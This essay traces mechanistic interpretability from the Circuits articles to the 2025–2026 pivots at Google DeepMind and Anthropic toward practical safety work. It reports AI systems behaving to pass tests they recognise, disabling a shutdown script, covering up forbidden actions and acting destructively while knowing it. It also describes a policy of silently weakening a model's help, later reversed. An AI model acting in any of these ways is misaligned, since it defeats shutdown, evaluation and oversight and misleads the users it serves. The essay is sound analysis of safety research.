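In March 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, the first in a series of articles on "circuits" inside an image-recognition network. They compared their work to early microscopy, which revealed cells and enabled a new kind of biology. They proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that the connections between features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In one circuit, a unit detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its input and wheels in the lower part.

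Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and wanted others to be able to disprove them. In 2021 Cammarata's group tested its account of curve-detecting units by setting the weights of such units by hand, and the handmade units behaved much like the trained ones. The result would have been equally good science even without a practical use.

Barez and colleagues credit the Circuits articles with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability, but trace interest in how networks work internally much further back. In 1991, for example, Jeffrey Elman reduced the activity inside a small language network to a few dimensions to follow how it changed as the network read a sentence word by word.

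### Safety, sales and national advantage

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) addressed companies and governments as well as scientists. He had left OpenAI with Olah to start Anthropic, which he runs. His main argument was about safety, in particular that a model can behave well and still be deceptive. He wanted a "brain scan" that would find lying, power-seeking and other faults, and expected it to take five to ten years. But he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

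Amodei also made a commercial case for interpretability. Some businesses avoid AI because they can't put limits on its mistakes, and the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win such customers, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest in it too. Competition could spread safety research this way, but it also gives companies a reason to do only as much as customers need. An explanation that satisfies a mortgage regulator may be far too shallow to show that a model is hiding its goals.

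The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a case for public money. It starts from the warning of a national commission in 2021 that leaders won't adopt AI they consider unreliable, and Congress won't fund it. If interpretability made advanced systems trustworthy, the military and other agencies could use them sooner, and the United States would keep its lead. The memo has three recommendations:

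- The government should make interpretability a priority in its national AI research plan and fund it through agencies such as DARPA.
- Agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to find and repair security weaknesses.
- Government buyers should prefer interpretable systems, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

The third recommendation would be hard to carry out now because, by the memo's own account, there is no agreed way to rank systems by interpretability. The memo's author thanks Lucius Bushnaq, who warned in 2023 that anyone who understood models deeply could also design better ones. The memo presents this possibility as a benefit, since understanding "could also lead to breakthroughs in designing more targeted systems".

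Each argument appeals to different funders, recruits and users.

| Interpretability as | Likely money | Likely recruits | Likely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | Academic grants | People curious about how networks work | Other researchers |
| Safety measure | AI companies and donors worried about AI risk | Safety researchers | Teams that test models before release |
| Commercial advantage | Investors | Engineers who want to build products | Lenders and others who must explain decisions |
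| National advantage | Federal research budgets | Government laboratories and contractors | Military and civilian agencies |

Amodei combined several of these appeals. He told academics that interpretability resembles basic science and often needs little computing power, and told neuroscientists that they could collect data far more easily from artificial networks than from brains. He also wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, which included Goodfire.

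The field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda. Longterm Wiki's rough estimate of worldwide spending is $50–100 million a year. Neither figure shows which argument persuaded people, and they may have joined simply because the models had become more interesting.

### Google DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering

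On 1 December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to start from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence, choose a task on today's models that would show progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

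Nanda's team took their main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used just two contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The subtracted direction may also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it would have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda's team doubted this but thought researchers should check for it.

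The field had spent years on sparse autoencoders, but they did no better than this simple vector. Nanda's team had worked on them for much of 2024, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity from a small number of concepts. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a lower error would make possible. The team learned more from practical tasks, which mostly disproved its prediction that probes built on sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs of whether a model recognises a person's name.

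The team gave other reasons for its disappointment. Sparse autoencoders always leave part of a model's activity unexplained. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part was doing. Most existing techniques also work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on agents that use tools. Meanwhile, the models had started to show behaviour worth investigating, including scheming and awareness of being tested.

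Some investigations turned out not to require examining a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They had planned to use more elaborate methods if necessary, but stopped there because they had their answer.

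Nanda and colleagues still allow exploratory research. A researcher can explore freely for about two weeks, with one extension, but must then find an objective test of the result. The test can be as simple as predicting what a change to the model will do. The team thinks some of the field should do undirected basic science, though its members disagree about how much. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up. They had given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on safety, which they said had always been the goal.

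They denied that they were trying to prove themselves useful to Google, and noted that researchers outside AI companies, including Stephen Casper, had argued for a similar approach. This is fair evidence that the idea did not come from management, but it doesn't establish whether the company would have supported a less practical programme for as long. Nanda, who had worried in 2023 about a field that rewards people for improving models, now wanted the field to reward measurable progress on safety.

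### Anthropic follows a year later

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had focused mainly on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year it had turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

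One reason was that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If models write out less of their reasoning, developers need tools that inspect their internal activity directly.

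Another reason was that models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed investigators who could find the cause of such incidents and explain it to the public. Finding the cause often depends on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted. Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and the team wanted to predict how training would shape a model's behaviour.

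Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes using interpretability to examine cases in which the model did something reckless or destructive for a user. The analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The outputs alone would not have shown whether it had acted knowingly or made a mistake.

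Anthropic is continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. Lindsey's team also wants to describe a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, whereas the old plan started from the smallest parts. According to Anthropic's *Research* page, the team studies how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety", a description that fits both the old programme and the new one.

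### Whether safety work can absorb a science

Both companies say they have moved these researchers towards safety, so the change isn't absorption into capabilities engineering, but the process is similar. The researchers keep their tools and skills, while practical needs have more influence over what they study. Google DeepMind's team can fairly reply that reverse-engineering was always a means to an end. The programme set out in *Zoom In* has lost more, because its goal was understanding itself.

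Safety work at a company is also close to product development. A company can release its models sooner if it can assess them faster, and it can sell a better model if its engineers find out why the current one misbehaves. One of the good examples Nanda's team cites is Constantin Venhoff's experiment, which recovered much of a reasoning model's mathematical ability by steering an ordinary model. The team valued it as a test of whether the researchers had understood what reasoning training does, but an engineer with no interest in that question could have chosen the same test.

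A team dropping research because it might delay a product would be stronger evidence of absorption. Neither announcement contains any sign of this, but outsiders can't see which projects a company turns down.

One argument for continuing the ambitious programme doesn't depend on the companies' motives. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post wrote that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries. They answer that many researchers already prefer it, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good by working on a practical problem.

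Lindsey's team supplied some evidence for the other side. In late 2025 he told Nanda's group that he found objective tests useful at the end of a project but not much help during it. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to the character. Only then did they ask whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. A two-week limit with one extension might well have ended the project too soon. Nanda's team thought Lindsey could safely relax the limit because he had early access to new models and unusually good judgement.

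Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to Nanda's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that detailed understanding helps most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be loyal or only pretending to be. His group had trained small language models in which most weights are zero, which leaves circuits simple enough to trace. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged progress on models designed to be interpretable, but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough to use on the largest models.

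Another objection is that measuring practical results displaces the goal of understanding, even when researchers intend to pursue both. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and are then compared with people who don't. Only the projects that win this comparison survive, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

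The post's example is a tool that Anthropic published in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a vector from inside the model into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents that used the tool also did better than the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

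But training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in it is true. According to the forum post, nobody can trace which part of the vector led to which words, and the first copy may describe thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. The tool is a reasonable source of leads for an auditor, but it explains very little about how the model produced the vector.

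The argument from Nanda's team also depends on how many people already do each kind of work. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of AI safety research, estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. The categories are loose, but those numbers made it reasonable to encourage newcomers to do pragmatic work. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction, so the case for adding another researcher to pragmatic work is weaker than it was in 2025.

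### Restrictions on AI help with research

If the large companies do less basic science, more of it will fall to outsiders, who increasingly need help from the companies' own models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on how much it would help people develop competing frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the original rule, under which Anthropic would make the model less effective for certain requests, such as help with building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported that users would not be told, although Anthropic did notify them when similar limits applied in biology and cybersecurity. The company expected the rule to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

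Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them it won't. Will Brown, research lead at the start-up Prime Intellect, said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Futurism reports his comment and Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong trade-off". Within two days of the release, Anthropic changed the rule. In its apps, an older model now answers the request and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to take over.

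The complaint matters for interpretability because studying models often involves training them. Someone studying how circuits form in a large model needs much of the same software as someone building the model to sell, and an automatic filter could fail to distinguish the two. Anthropic says its filters "narrowly target frontier LLM development" and should leave most AI research unaffected. The rule neither restricts nor exempts interpretability by name.

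Anthropic also admits that it prioritized broad coverage over precision to launch sooner. It warned in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that its safeguards as a whole would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they would act in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of those harmless requests may well involve interpretability, but there are no figures on how many. The visible version of the safeguards does less damage than the hidden one, under which a researcher could have received a deliberately weakened answer and concluded that the idea itself was bad.

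Anthropic adopted the rule to avoid the risk of speeding up developers who lack adequate safeguards. The safety researchers who argued for secrecy in 2023 had a similar fear, but they wanted to withhold findings, while Anthropic withheld a model's help with research. Its staff could still use the unrestricted model, and the company's examples of internal use include investigating a new direction for steering a model.

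### Whether understanding makes models safer

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues centers on whether understanding a model makes it safer. They think knowledge of a model's mechanisms can help people edit its knowledge, steer it and monitor it, and can add to the evidence from ordinary testing. The main reason to look inside a model is to address the failures that ordinary testing misses, but they say it isn't clear that current methods are suitable or sufficient for this.

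They treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many and leave open when a developer needs it. They present the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six approaches with different strengths, without choosing between them. Of the other four, one is to study how models change during training, and another is to try to get models to interpret themselves.

Barez and colleagues also describe ways interpretability could make things worse. An incomplete explanation can give developers false confidence, and a method that works in the laboratory can fail once a model is in use. Attackers can exploit published mechanisms. Interpretability also takes money and researchers from other safety work, which is a serious loss if testing or better training data would have solved the same problem.

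The Sonnet 4.5 audit is one of the best examples of interpretability improving safety, but the benefit was indirect. Interpretability improved the measurement, which could not make the model safer until someone acted on the result.
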